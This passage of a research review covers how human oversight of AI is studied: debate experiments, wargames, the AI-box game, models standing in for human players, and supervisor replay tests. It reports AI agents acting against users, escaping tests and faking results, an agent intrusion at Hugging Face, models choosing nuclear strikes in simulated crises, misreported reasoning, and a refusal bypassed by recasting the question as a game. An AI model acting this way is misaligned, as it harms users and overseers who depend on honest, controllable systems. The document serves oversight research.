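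OpenAI has since listed monitoring and incident response among four areas for improvement. CyberScoop reports that staff will be alerted within 30 minutes of a problem and that work will pause automatically if the problem isn't resolved. In signal detection terms, the automatic pause shifts the criterion towards stopping when people are slow or unsure, but it doesn't make them better at recognising danger.

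### Who was missing from the table

Players in the RAND and institute exercises mostly took the roles of ministers or government agencies, but on-call staff, security teams and a software maintainer made the important early decisions in 2026. In the Hugging Face incident, politicians became involved only after the agents had acted, when a congressional subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing.

An exercise for on-call staff could use evidence from real incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Researchers could mix early warnings from such incidents with harmless alerts and ask engineers which tests they would stop. Unlike a cabinet discussion, this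 would let researchers count hits and false alarms. However, the engineers would know they were in an exercise, so they would probably be more suspicious than on an ordinary night shift.

### Preparation and prediction

Girven writes that the goal of RAND's exercises is "not prediction but preparedness." Others use similar exercises to help predict events. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, drew on about 25 of them.

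Preparing for a crisis requires some idea of which problems are likely, but not the date or the company involved. A government with a limited budget may have to choose between, say, weapons against rogue data centres and better night-time alerts for engineers, and the choice depends on what it expects to happen. Comparing older exercises with later events is therefore useful even if the exercises' designers never meant to predict anything.

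Intelligence Rising's designers set the game's pace of AI progress in 2019 and 2020. They deliberately made it faster than they expected so that players would consider the possibility, which also kept the game's political world familiar. To their surprise, the faster pace proved more accurate than their own estimates.

The game was less accurate in predicting which companies would lead AI development. It concentrated on large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and treated start-ups as outside shocks. By 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had concluded that small start-ups were producing the most innovative AI and the best products. The designers had expected AI products to become popular quickly, but hadn't specifically anticipated ChatGPT's release.

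Both the success and the failure concern the designers' assumptions, so neither is evidence of whether players' behaviour predicts how real leaders would act. The designers also judged their own record after the fact, and they got the pace right partly because they had deliberately exaggerated it.

Players in The Robot Insurgency expected it to be hard to tell who was behind an attack by AI agents, and an intrusion at Hugging Face allows a limited comparison. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still didn't know which model had powered the intruder. Five days later, it and OpenAI jointly identified OpenAI's models as the source. The uncertainty might have lasted much longer if the attacker had wanted to stay hidden.

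Hugging Face's staff also tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Smith and colleagues' list of needs doesn't include this problem. The players in the Robot Insurgency had asked for AI tools for cyberdefence, but apparently hadn't considered that the tools might block their requests.

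## Games that test people who judge AI arguments

The software maintainer who rejected an agent's malicious code could read what the agent had sent, but overseers can't always check the work they're given. A mathematician may receive a proof too long to follow, and a health official may have to act on an AI's review of ten thousand research papers. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising an AI that knows more or can do more than its supervisor.

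Judging games reproduce this problem on a small scale, using questions whose answers the researcher knows but the judge can't check directly. The best-known version is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to train AI. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, a person picks the winner, and training rewards the winning copy. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. A language model can replace the human judge, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, but the original proposal relies on human judgement.

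### How the debate game works

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions about science fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Two debaters read the story, but the judge didn't. The judge began by stating how likely each answer seemed. The debaters then wrote opening statements at the same time, each defending the answer the researchers had assigned them. Each statement could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted quotations that appeared in the story, so the judge knew they were genuine. After each round, the judge could ask questions and revise the probabilities, then either stop or take a small penalty for another round.

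The judge's score was:

log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge extended the debate. Before the penalty for extensions, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1, one who gives the right answer 80% scores −0.32, and one who gives it only 5% scores −4.32, so confident mistakes lower the score sharply. For a judge at 80%, another round improves the score only if it raises p to at least about 83%. The main measure is accuracy, the share of sessions in which the judge favoured the right answer.

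For comparison, Michael and colleagues ran sessions with a single adviser, which they call consultancy. The adviser defends one answer and may write twice as much per round as each debater. That answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right 50% of the time.

### People in the AI's part

Language models were too weak for such debates when Irving and his colleagues proposed them. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) suggested that people play the debaters, so that psychologists could start studying judges without waiting for better AI. They wanted to know whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. That is harder to answer than whether honest debaters usually win, since they may win only because their opponents are unpractised at lying.

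Irving and Askell also listed what a good task needs. The researchers must know the answer, the wrong answer must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. The judge must also be able to check some of what the debaters say, so a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw would not be useful. Irving and Askell suspected that debate helps judges above some level of ability and misleads those below it.

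In one prototype, two players saw a picture of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was. The judge saw only the rectangles the players drew and a single pixel that each player could reveal at the end. Honest players usually won by pressing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller areas. But a judge could spoil the game by asking both players to list as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is much harder for a human liar. It might not be harder for a lying AI, so results that depended on this trick might not apply to AI debaters.

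In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a longer series of human debates on physics problems. They found rules that made it harder for a dishonest debater to dodge questions or change the meaning of a claim between rounds, but they found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a false conclusion in which almost every step is right and neither debater knows which step is wrong. The honest debater can say only that there must be an error somewhere, which a dishonest debater can also say about a long argument that is sound.

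Suppose a judge faces a 100-step argument and thinks it equally likely that every step is right or that exactly one is wrong. She checks a random step and finds it right. This was certain to happen if the argument is sound and 99% likely if it is flawed, so her confidence that it is sound rises only from 50% to 50.3%. To reach 95%, she would have to check 95 steps without finding an error, so the debate would save her almost no work.

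Barnes and Christiano believed they could make such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples but no success rates, so the debates show that the flaw exists but not how often it would mislead a judge.

### Judging a story without reading it

The story game avoids much of this difficulty, because a single quotation can often settle the question. Michael and colleagues had 19 participants take turns as debaters and judges, including 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. In some sessions, GPT-4 played the expert. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used only AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. Twenty-one trained judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

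| Who argued | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% of 154 sessions | 74% of 96 sessions |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% of 87 sessions | 80% of 76 sessions |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

In a separate experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges with no adviser got 60% right on a different set of 24 questions. Because the questions differed, the gain from debate is clearly large but not exactly 28 percentage points. Judges did equally well whether they questioned the debaters or just read a finished transcript.

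The advantage of human debaters over a human adviser in the first row is less certain, with a 95% interval from about zero to 21 points. Michael and colleagues also introduced the single adviser four months into the project, so the judges and their experience differed between conditions.

GPT-4's results in the second row are explained by how poorly it defended wrong answers. Judges were right in 87% of sessions when it defended the wrong answer, and in only 74% when it defended the right one. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time. Relying on a single adviser can therefore look safe in an experiment just because the AI isn't yet good at defending falsehoods.

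Both teams read through the sessions that judges got wrong. With a single adviser, the most common cause was that the judge couldn't get a dishonest adviser to reveal the passage that would have settled the question, which accounted for 52% of the errors in the first study and 74% in the second. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to produce that passage. Judges of debates most often erred because the honest debater had overlooked or misused good evidence.

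### Missing information and missing skill

Debate worked in these games largely because the debaters found evidence that the judge could understand immediately. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their experts and judges differed "only in access to information". A real overseer may have all the information but lack the skill to use it.

Suppose an agent rewrites a company's encryption code, and the reviewer has every line on her screen. One AI warns her that a line reuses a number that must never repeat, and another replies that the repetition is harmless here. She needs to know enough cryptography to tell which AI is right. Quoting the line doesn't help her, because she has already read it. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert who is sure of an answer from long experience might still be unable to write down a reason that a layperson could check.

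Some oversight does resemble the story game. If an agent's log has 50,000 lines and a second AI points to the line that shows the agent deleting a customer's files, the reviewer can see the problem for herself. The two studies' results are most likely to apply to cases like this, provided the reviewer can trust that the line is quoted accurately. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could invent a different story.

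Overseers also usually work with systems that are right much more often than the single adviser in these games, and this changes which method looks best.

### Judges with opinions of their own

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19 as their topic because people have strong views about it, as they would not about an unfamiliar science fiction story. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs and half with sceptical ones, to decide whether claims about COVID-19 were true. The debaters and advisers were copies of GPT-4o that could cite scientific sources. The paper's breakdown lets readers separate the sessions in which the single adviser was right from those in which it was wrong.

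| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (448 sessions) | 63% | 70% |
| One adviser, defending the right answer (218) | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, defending the wrong answer (230) | 61% | 37% |

Judges' final accuracy averaged 60% across the sessions with one adviser, ten points lower than with debate. This average understates how much the adviser swayed judges, because its good and bad effects nearly cancelled out. Debate's advantage was 15 points among judges with mainstream beliefs and about five among sceptics, though the smaller difference could be chance.

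If judges behaved the same way with a more accurate adviser, they would reach as many correct verdicts with a single adviser as with debate once the adviser was right about 70% of the time. Above that, they would reach more with the adviser alone. They would still accept most of its errors, but this would not be visible in their overall accuracy.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people an AI chatbot and four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants lacked the training to answer, which is closer to a gap in skill than hiding a passage from them would be. They knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right, and it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Half the participants read its arguments for both answers before questioning it.

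People got 55% of the questions right on their own and 71% after talking to the chatbot. This was significantly below the chatbot's own 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers. On the questions the chatbot originally got wrong, 72 of the 192 final answers were right. In 20 of those cases, the chatbot switched to the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues found only 40 cases in which the participant had drawn out a contradiction or put together useful information by questioning the chatbot, about a fifth of the 192 chances to catch an error.

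Reading both sides helped people when the chatbot was wrong, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall. It also made them move less towards the chatbot's answer in general, so some of the benefit may have come from greater caution. This was a weaker aid than a full debate, since the two sides never replied to each other. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the large gains in the story game would appear where judges lack training.

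### A debate with a stronger model

A larger study used a recent model and no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". They recruited 507 people online, about half of whom started with a false general belief about their topic. Each person judged one debate or questioned one adviser.

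Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% in the main debate condition and fell from 51% to 49% with a single adviser. The rise is statistically significant, but the debate group happened to start well below chance, so even people who changed their answers at random would have tended to improve. Two other groups also read a debate and answered the same question again before discussing it with anyone. Across all three groups, about 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% (interval roughly 53% to 64% for the final figure). Debate probably helps people even when there is no hidden text, but these judges' accuracy remained much closer to chance than that of the readers of Khan's transcripts.

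The comparison with the single adviser is inconclusive. Only 80 people had one, and although their final accuracy differed from that of the 324 by ten points, the true gap could be anywhere from about −2 to 22 points.

Group discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy, which was 63% before people talked to each other and 62% afterwards. Carro and colleagues also calculated that if groups had voted, with more weight for confident members, the groups would have been right 65% of the time, which isn't clearly better than individuals.

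Confidence was a useful signal in this study, where the most confident quarter or so of judgements were right 75% of the time. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) collected 297 judgements of debates that researchers had deliberately manipulated. In those debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and self-reported expertise didn't help. An organisation that sent only low-confidence verdicts to a second reviewer could miss the cases in which an AI had misled the first reviewer.

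Carro and colleagues' questions still concern facts a judge could look up and, as they note, require little reasoning. They also wrote the true and false statements themselves, without having experts verify them. A better test of judges who lack the relevant skill would give them a complete program containing a planted flaw that takes expertise to recognise, then compare their hits and false alarms under debate with those under a single adviser that is usually right.

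### The AI-box game

In the AI-box game, one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to release it. The gatekeeper has sole power to do so and may refuse for any reason or none. The two type to each other for at least two hours, with no opponent to point out any lies the AI player tells. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky devised the game in 2002 to answer people who thought a highly intelligent AI would be safe if it could communicate only by text. He played the AI against two gatekeepers that year, for stakes of $10 and $20, and both let him out.

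The players agree to reveal only the outcome. Yudkowsky's reason is that observers who read the conversation could tell themselves that they would have resisted. But secrecy also prevents researchers from finding out what changed the gatekeeper's mind, or from repeating the conversation with someone else. Yudkowsky accepted only volunteers who favoured confining AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded to release it. They may have been more stubborn than a typical overseer, or more interested in the argument. They also knew that the "AI" was human and that releasing him would harm nobody. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They show that a confident gatekeeper can give way in a game, but researchers can't estimate from two hand-picked volunteers how often real gatekeepers would.

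## Language models in place of human players

Wargame researchers would need hundreds of expert teams to measure the effect of an AI adviser. Such teams are scarce, so language models are a tempting substitute. A researcher can give a model the briefing a human player would receive, ask it to respond as that person would, and repeat the game many times. Having a model play a defence minister costs no more than having it play a student. League and Dawson (2026) write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that researchers can run hundreds of games in hours with model players, compared with dozens over months with people.

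### What would have to match

For the results to describe human overseers, simulated players must make errors about as often as people do and differ from one another as much as people do. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of planted faults. Two reviewers will both miss only 9% if their misses are independent, but 30% if they miss the same faults, in which case the second reviewer adds nothing. Repeated runs of one model share its biases, which League and Dawson compare to a butcher's thumb on the scale, so adding runs makes the estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

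Simulated players must also respond to changes as people do. If a clearer log helps people catch more faults, it should help simulated reviewers by a similar amount. Their reasons matter too, because a simulated reviewer that approves a command for a different reason than a person would may react differently when the researcher changes the display.

Models have a mixed record of responding like people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that repeated 156 published experiments with models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A researcher who tested ten useless warnings on such a model might conclude that most of them worked. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026)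 reports that GPT-4 reproduced only 46% to 63% of interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another, as when a warning helps beginners more than experts.

Even a close match can mean little. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, point out that a simulation that ignores the treatment will still match a human effect that is close to zero. Under a common statistical test, a prediction of no effect passes whenever:

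|b| + 1.645 × SE < δ

Here b is the effect in people, SE is its standard error, and δ is the largest mismatch the researcher will accept. With b = 0.05, SE = 0.06 and δ = 0.20, the left side is about 0.15, so a prediction of zero passes. In data from 70 survey experiments, GPT-4's predictions matched 58 of 156 human effects, but a prediction of zero would have matched 42 of those 58. The other 16 are evidence that GPT-4 picked up something about people. A simulation that didn't respond to the treatments would have produced only one or two such matches.

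### Experts and models in a US-China crisis

*Human vs. Machine* compares language models with national security experts, the hardest kind of player to recruit. The earlier version of the paper had 107 experts in 21 teams, and the latest has 214 in 48.

Each team advised the US president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan. Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group, and the group's commander wanted to use a new AI defence system. The researchers varied how accurately the system had identified threats in tests (70–85% or 95–99%) and how well the crew had trained with it. In the first move, teams recommended orders ranging from holding fire at all costs to letting the AI choose targets and fire by itself. In the second move, the president had set the system to fully automatic, regardless of the team's advice, and it had killed Chinese fishermen. China then either tried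 to take control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan or called for calm, and teams chose responses such as diplomacy, cyber operations or an attack.

The researchers gave the same material to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each simulated game, one model wrote a discussion among six players and then stated their decision. The researchers ran 80 games for each version of the instructions.

For 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5's rate of choosing the action did not differ significantly from the experts' rate. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. However, the comparison could miss large differences. If 20% of human teams chose an action, a model would have to choose it in about 43% of its games for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 16 matches therefore don't make GPT-3.5, the oldest model, a good stand-in for experts. It was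 also 23 percentage points more likely than either of the others to recommend firing at Chinese vessels, so a researcher's choice of model could change the conclusion.

China's behaviour affected the choices of both people and models. The weapon's accuracy had no detectable effect on either group's choices, but a model that ignored the accuracy figure would have agreed with people just as well. In the earlier version, accuracy did affect the choices of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

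GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let the AI choose targets while a person decided whether to fire. Someone who relied on those models would have overestimated how readily experts hand part of the decision to an AI.

The simulated discussions were a poor substitute for real ones because the players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to discuss the options. The researchers call this "farcical harmony". Longer discussions made the models' decisions more aggressive. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams, but the two models also chose more actions in total, which moved them further from the teams. The researchers chose a length of about 1,050 words per move after seeing these results, so they partly fitted the simulation to the people it was supposed to predict.

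Changing the simulated players' backgrounds made no significant difference to their choices, even when the researchers described everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath. Real teams behave differently because their members differ, so a simulation in which pacifists and sociopaths make the same choices can't show how often a team would overrule its leader, as one team did in the cyber-nuclear wargame.

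### Launch decisions with an AI's advice

Tao also ran the simulated North Korean crisis with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the players, ten times for each model in each condition. The table compares the models' launches in the final crisis with the human players' launches.

| Player | No AI advice | Advice from an AI with a good record |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3 of 34 (9%) | 11 of 35 (31%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 (90%) |
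| GPT-4 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 (40%) |

The advice pushed people and models in the same direction, and an earlier AI failure reduced launches in all three groups. The models were much less useful for estimating the size of the effect. GPT-3.5's launch rate was almost three times the human rate. GPT-4's rate of 40% was closer, but it came from only ten runs, so the 95% interval is about 17% to 69%. Even if the advice had no effect on GPT-4, all four of its launches would fall in one of the two conditions about 9% of the time. More runs would have improved the estimate of GPT-4's behaviour without improving the estimate of people's behaviour.

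The models' stated reasons weren't reliable either. For five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5's explanations left out the AI's advice and described the warning indicators themselves as dangerous, although the model had never launched on those indicators alone. People also misreport their reasons, as the pilots who "remembered" nonexistent cues did, but a model's false explanation isn't necessarily evidence about a person's.

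### Newer models

These models are long out of date, and better ones might make better stand-ins, though newer evidence gives this only limited support. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers in 165 tasks with a customer-service agent, and 31 models played the same customers. On an index of realism from 0 to 100, people scored 92.7 when compared with other people, and the best model scored 76.0. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic. The simulated customers were too cooperative. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting, and they rated its work more favourably than people did.

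Objecting to mistakes is most of an overseer's job, so this is a serious flaw for studies of oversight. But customers aren't trained reviewers, and a simulation of reviewers might fail differently.

Wang and Hu (2026) ran a more direct test in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*. In the original experiment, people read the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Depending on the subject, they relied on it 83% to 90% of the time when the wording was confident and 6% to 15% when it was hesitant. The closest model's reliance rates differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were wrong by 8.3 points. Wang and Hu calculate that assuming no difference between subjects would give a smaller error, 4.6 points,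 and that a second human sample of the same size would be wrong by about 3.5. They tested only open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so today's best models might do better.

Shao and colleagues tested a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on experiments in which people learned how many others wanted action on climate change. The information shifted people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations, but shifted the simulated people's beliefs by only 0.065. Because GPT-3.5 had instead exaggerated the effect of an AI's advice, researchers can't correct for such errors by assuming that models always overreact.

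### Nuclear crises between models

Some games have no human players and aren't meant to predict how people would play. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

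According to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Claude used them in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, although the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. To imitate accidents, the software sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more forceful one, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened this way. The study's tallies include these accidents, so they may overstate how often the models chose to use nuclear weapons.

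In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that treating games played by language models as wargames is a "category error", because wargames are a way to study human judgement. They suspect that models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and has little about accepting defeat. League and Dawson suggest that the game's design may be responsible. In their tests, models avoided war until one side received an explicit goal of settling a border dispute on its terms. They ran each version only a few times and also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't yet say which explanation is right.

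All of them agree that these games provide little evidence about how people would fight a war. League and Dawson still want to study models' decisions for their own sake, because officials may come to rely on models for advice. Payne's games are relevant to whether an AI adviser tends to recommend strikes, which an official using one needs to know. Testing whether the official would follow the recommendation requires human participants. Measuring a model's tendency to recommend strikes also requires care, because its response can depend on how the decision is presented. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

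### Scoring an intervention by replay

Research on models as supervisors can also improve how researchers study human supervisors. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulates an online shop where an AI agent handles refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Before each action that the agent can't undo, a second model, the supervisor, receives a record of the work so far and may replace the action. It can replace only one action per run, and it isn't told whether the run would fail without intervention.

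The software then restores the shop to that moment and lets the agent continue five times with the replacement and five times with its original action. If the agent succeeds five times with the replacement and once without, the intervention scores 80 percentage points. The comparison is needed because agents sometimes recover without help. Canale and Soulis also deduct five points for every interruption to get a net score. The gains reported below exclude that deduction.

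| Supervisor | Stepped in on failing runs (of 62) | Average gain on failing runs | Stepped in on successful runs (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | 45.5 points | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | 43.5 points | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 35.5 points | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 32.9 points | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 30.6 points | 3 |

All five supervisors would have looked nearly perfect if judged only by how often they stepped in on failing runs. GPT-6.1 Sol stepped in on every failing run but helped a third less than Gemini did. It often stepped in early and made the agent read a document, but the agent could still make its mistake afterwards. When Sol instead saw the whole run after it ended and was aware that it had failed, its corrections gained 45.2 points. A supervisor that is good at explaining failures may therefore be worse at preventing them.

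Researchers could score people in the same way. In Hossain's experiment, a reviewer who blocked the forbidden report got full credit, but nobody checked whether the agent would then have sent the same data by another route. A replay would show that. Replays require a workplace that software can restore exactly, so they suit simulated shops and code better than conversations with customers. A run has 17 decision points on average, so each person could supervise only a few runs. Because 71% of these runs were heading for failure, a study of people would need many more successful runs to measure the effect of needless interruptions.

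### Where models help, and where they don't

Models are useful for preparing an experiment. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants to revise a study before people take it. A researcher who plans a mock workplace could have models attempt the tasks first to find unclear instructions or a planted fault that the automatic checks reveal by mistake. Panda and Reddie recommend models for writing scenarios, preparing answers to questions that players may ask, and searching notes from post-game discussions. If a model does any of this badly, the researcher can notice and fix the mistakes before drawing conclusions about people.

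Models can also reduce the number of human responses a study needs. Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, which uses real responses to correct simulated ones. Suppose a model predicts that reviewers would approve 20% of 1,000 dangerous commands. Real reviewers then judge 100 of those commands, chosen at random, and approve 45%, where the model had predicted 25%. The model was 20 points too low on that sample, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 40%. The correction is valid even if the model is poor, but it reduces the number of responses needed only if the model's predictions correlate with people's decisions. It also can't make volunteers' decisions representative of professionals' decisions.

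Without decisions made by people, researchers can't use a model to measure how often overseers err. Records of real work provide only some of this information. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds simulated users from recorded coding sessions and compares their replies with what the real users wrote, including objections to the agent's actions. But the recordings don't identify the mistakes that users missed.

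Some errors also come from human limits that a model doesn't share. Hullman and colleagues note that some researchers favour simulated respondents for long questionnaires because they don't get tired. Their lack of fatigue is a reason not to use them in a study of approval fatigue.

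## How the exercise differs from the job

Participants can get tired and bored in an hour-long exercise, but it can't reproduce a year of approving an agent's commands. The exercise also tends to contain far more faults than real work does, and its outcome has no real consequences. Some of these differences make people look more careful than they are on the job and others less, so each needs its own correction.

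### How often the AI goes wrong

The overseer in the earlier worked example stopped 80% of faulty actions and 10% of sound ones when 40 actions in every 100 were faulty. If she did equally well at a base rate of 1%, then in 10,000 actions she would stop 80 of the 100 faulty ones and 990 of the 9,900 sound ones. With p as the base rate, the share of her stops that are justified is:

pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

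This share falls from 84% at a base rate of 40% to about 7.5% at 1%.

An overseer who is wrong 12 times out of 13 when she stops the agent will probably become more reluctant to stop it. Suppose her criterion moves from 0.22 to 1.2 while her sensitivity stays at 2.12. If Φ is the function that turns a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion, her new rates are:

H = Φ(d′/2 − c) = Φ(−0.14) ≈ 0.44

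F = Φ(−d′/2 − c) = Φ(−2.26) ≈ 0.012

She now misses more than half of the faults, although she can tell good actions from bad as well as before.

Her new policy may be sensible. In 10,000 actions, she misses 36 more faults but makes 872 fewer wrong stops, which does less harm overall unless a missed fault is more than about 24 times as harmful as a wrong stop. If she only wanted to make as many correct decisions as possible, she would stop even fewer actions. The best criterion would then be ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′, which is about 0.19 at a base rate of 40% and 2.17 at 1%. With a criterion of 2.17, she would catch only 13% of faults.

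Psychologists call people's tendency to miss rare targets the low-prevalence effect, and have studied it mostly with pictures. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) cite an early experiment in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time and 30% of targets that appeared 1% of the time. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved 1.80 standard deviations towards answering "absent", a very large shift, but their sensitivity didn't change significantly.

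The true shift is probably somewhat smaller, though its direction is much more certain than its size. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which often means that small studies with weak results went unpublished. More than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons also lacked the necessary data.

The best workplace evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where radiologists find about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months, which raised the share of cases with cancer to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory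 session and missed 12% of the same cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists may have been a little better at recognising cancer in the laboratory as well as more willing to report it. With only 50 cancers, the difference in d′ could also be due to chance.

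Evans and colleagues consider motivation an unlikely explanation, since the radiologists should have cared more about cases they thought were real patients. But the radiologists also knew in the laboratory that they were being tested, which may have made them more attentive. Whatever the causes, a laboratory test alone would have made these radiologists look considerably better at finding cancer than they were at work.

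Laboratory studies can also exaggerate the effect of rarity. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift toward reporting no target was about one standard deviation larger in experiments that told people after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Someone who approves an agent's commands rarely gets feedback this quickly. In some classification tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and begin to count milder cases as targets when clear ones become rare. A reviewer who hasn't seen a dangerous command for weeks might then start blocking commands that are merely unusual.

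Some misses may be slips of the hand. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last response. A developer who presses Enter out of habit and notices the problem half a second later would benefit from the same option. The radiologists' errors are harder to explain this way, because they had to write a report on each case.

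Researchers know that they inflate the base rate of faults, but a lower rate requires much more reviewing time. If 1% of actions are faulty, one person has to review about 2,000 actions to see 20 faults. That would take about 18 hours of continuous reviewing at 33 seconds per request, the speed of Hossain's reviewers with the best interface. Even then, someone who caught 16 of the 20 faults could have a true hit rate from 58% to 92%. If 40% of actions are faulty, the person can see 20 faults by reviewing about 50 actions, which takes less than half an hour.

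Spreading the exercise over many people keeps faults rare and still gives a good estimate for the group. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage, and found that players were very poor at detecting extremely rare items. The Claude Code test similarly planted only one dangerous command per tester, which can't show whether any particular tester is a good overseer.

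### A substitute for the real decision

An exercise with a realistic base rate can still give people a task unlike the real job. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the design of studies in more than 100 papers, where participants' tasks included predicting criminal reoffending, diagnosing diseases, counting jellybeans and choosing medicine for aliens. Invented tasks need no special training and let researchers control what participants already know, but Lai and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to real applications.

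*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a substitute task gives the same results as the decision it stands for. Both experiments used the same 24 photographs of food and a simulated AI that judged whether each plate exceeded a certain percentage of fat. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

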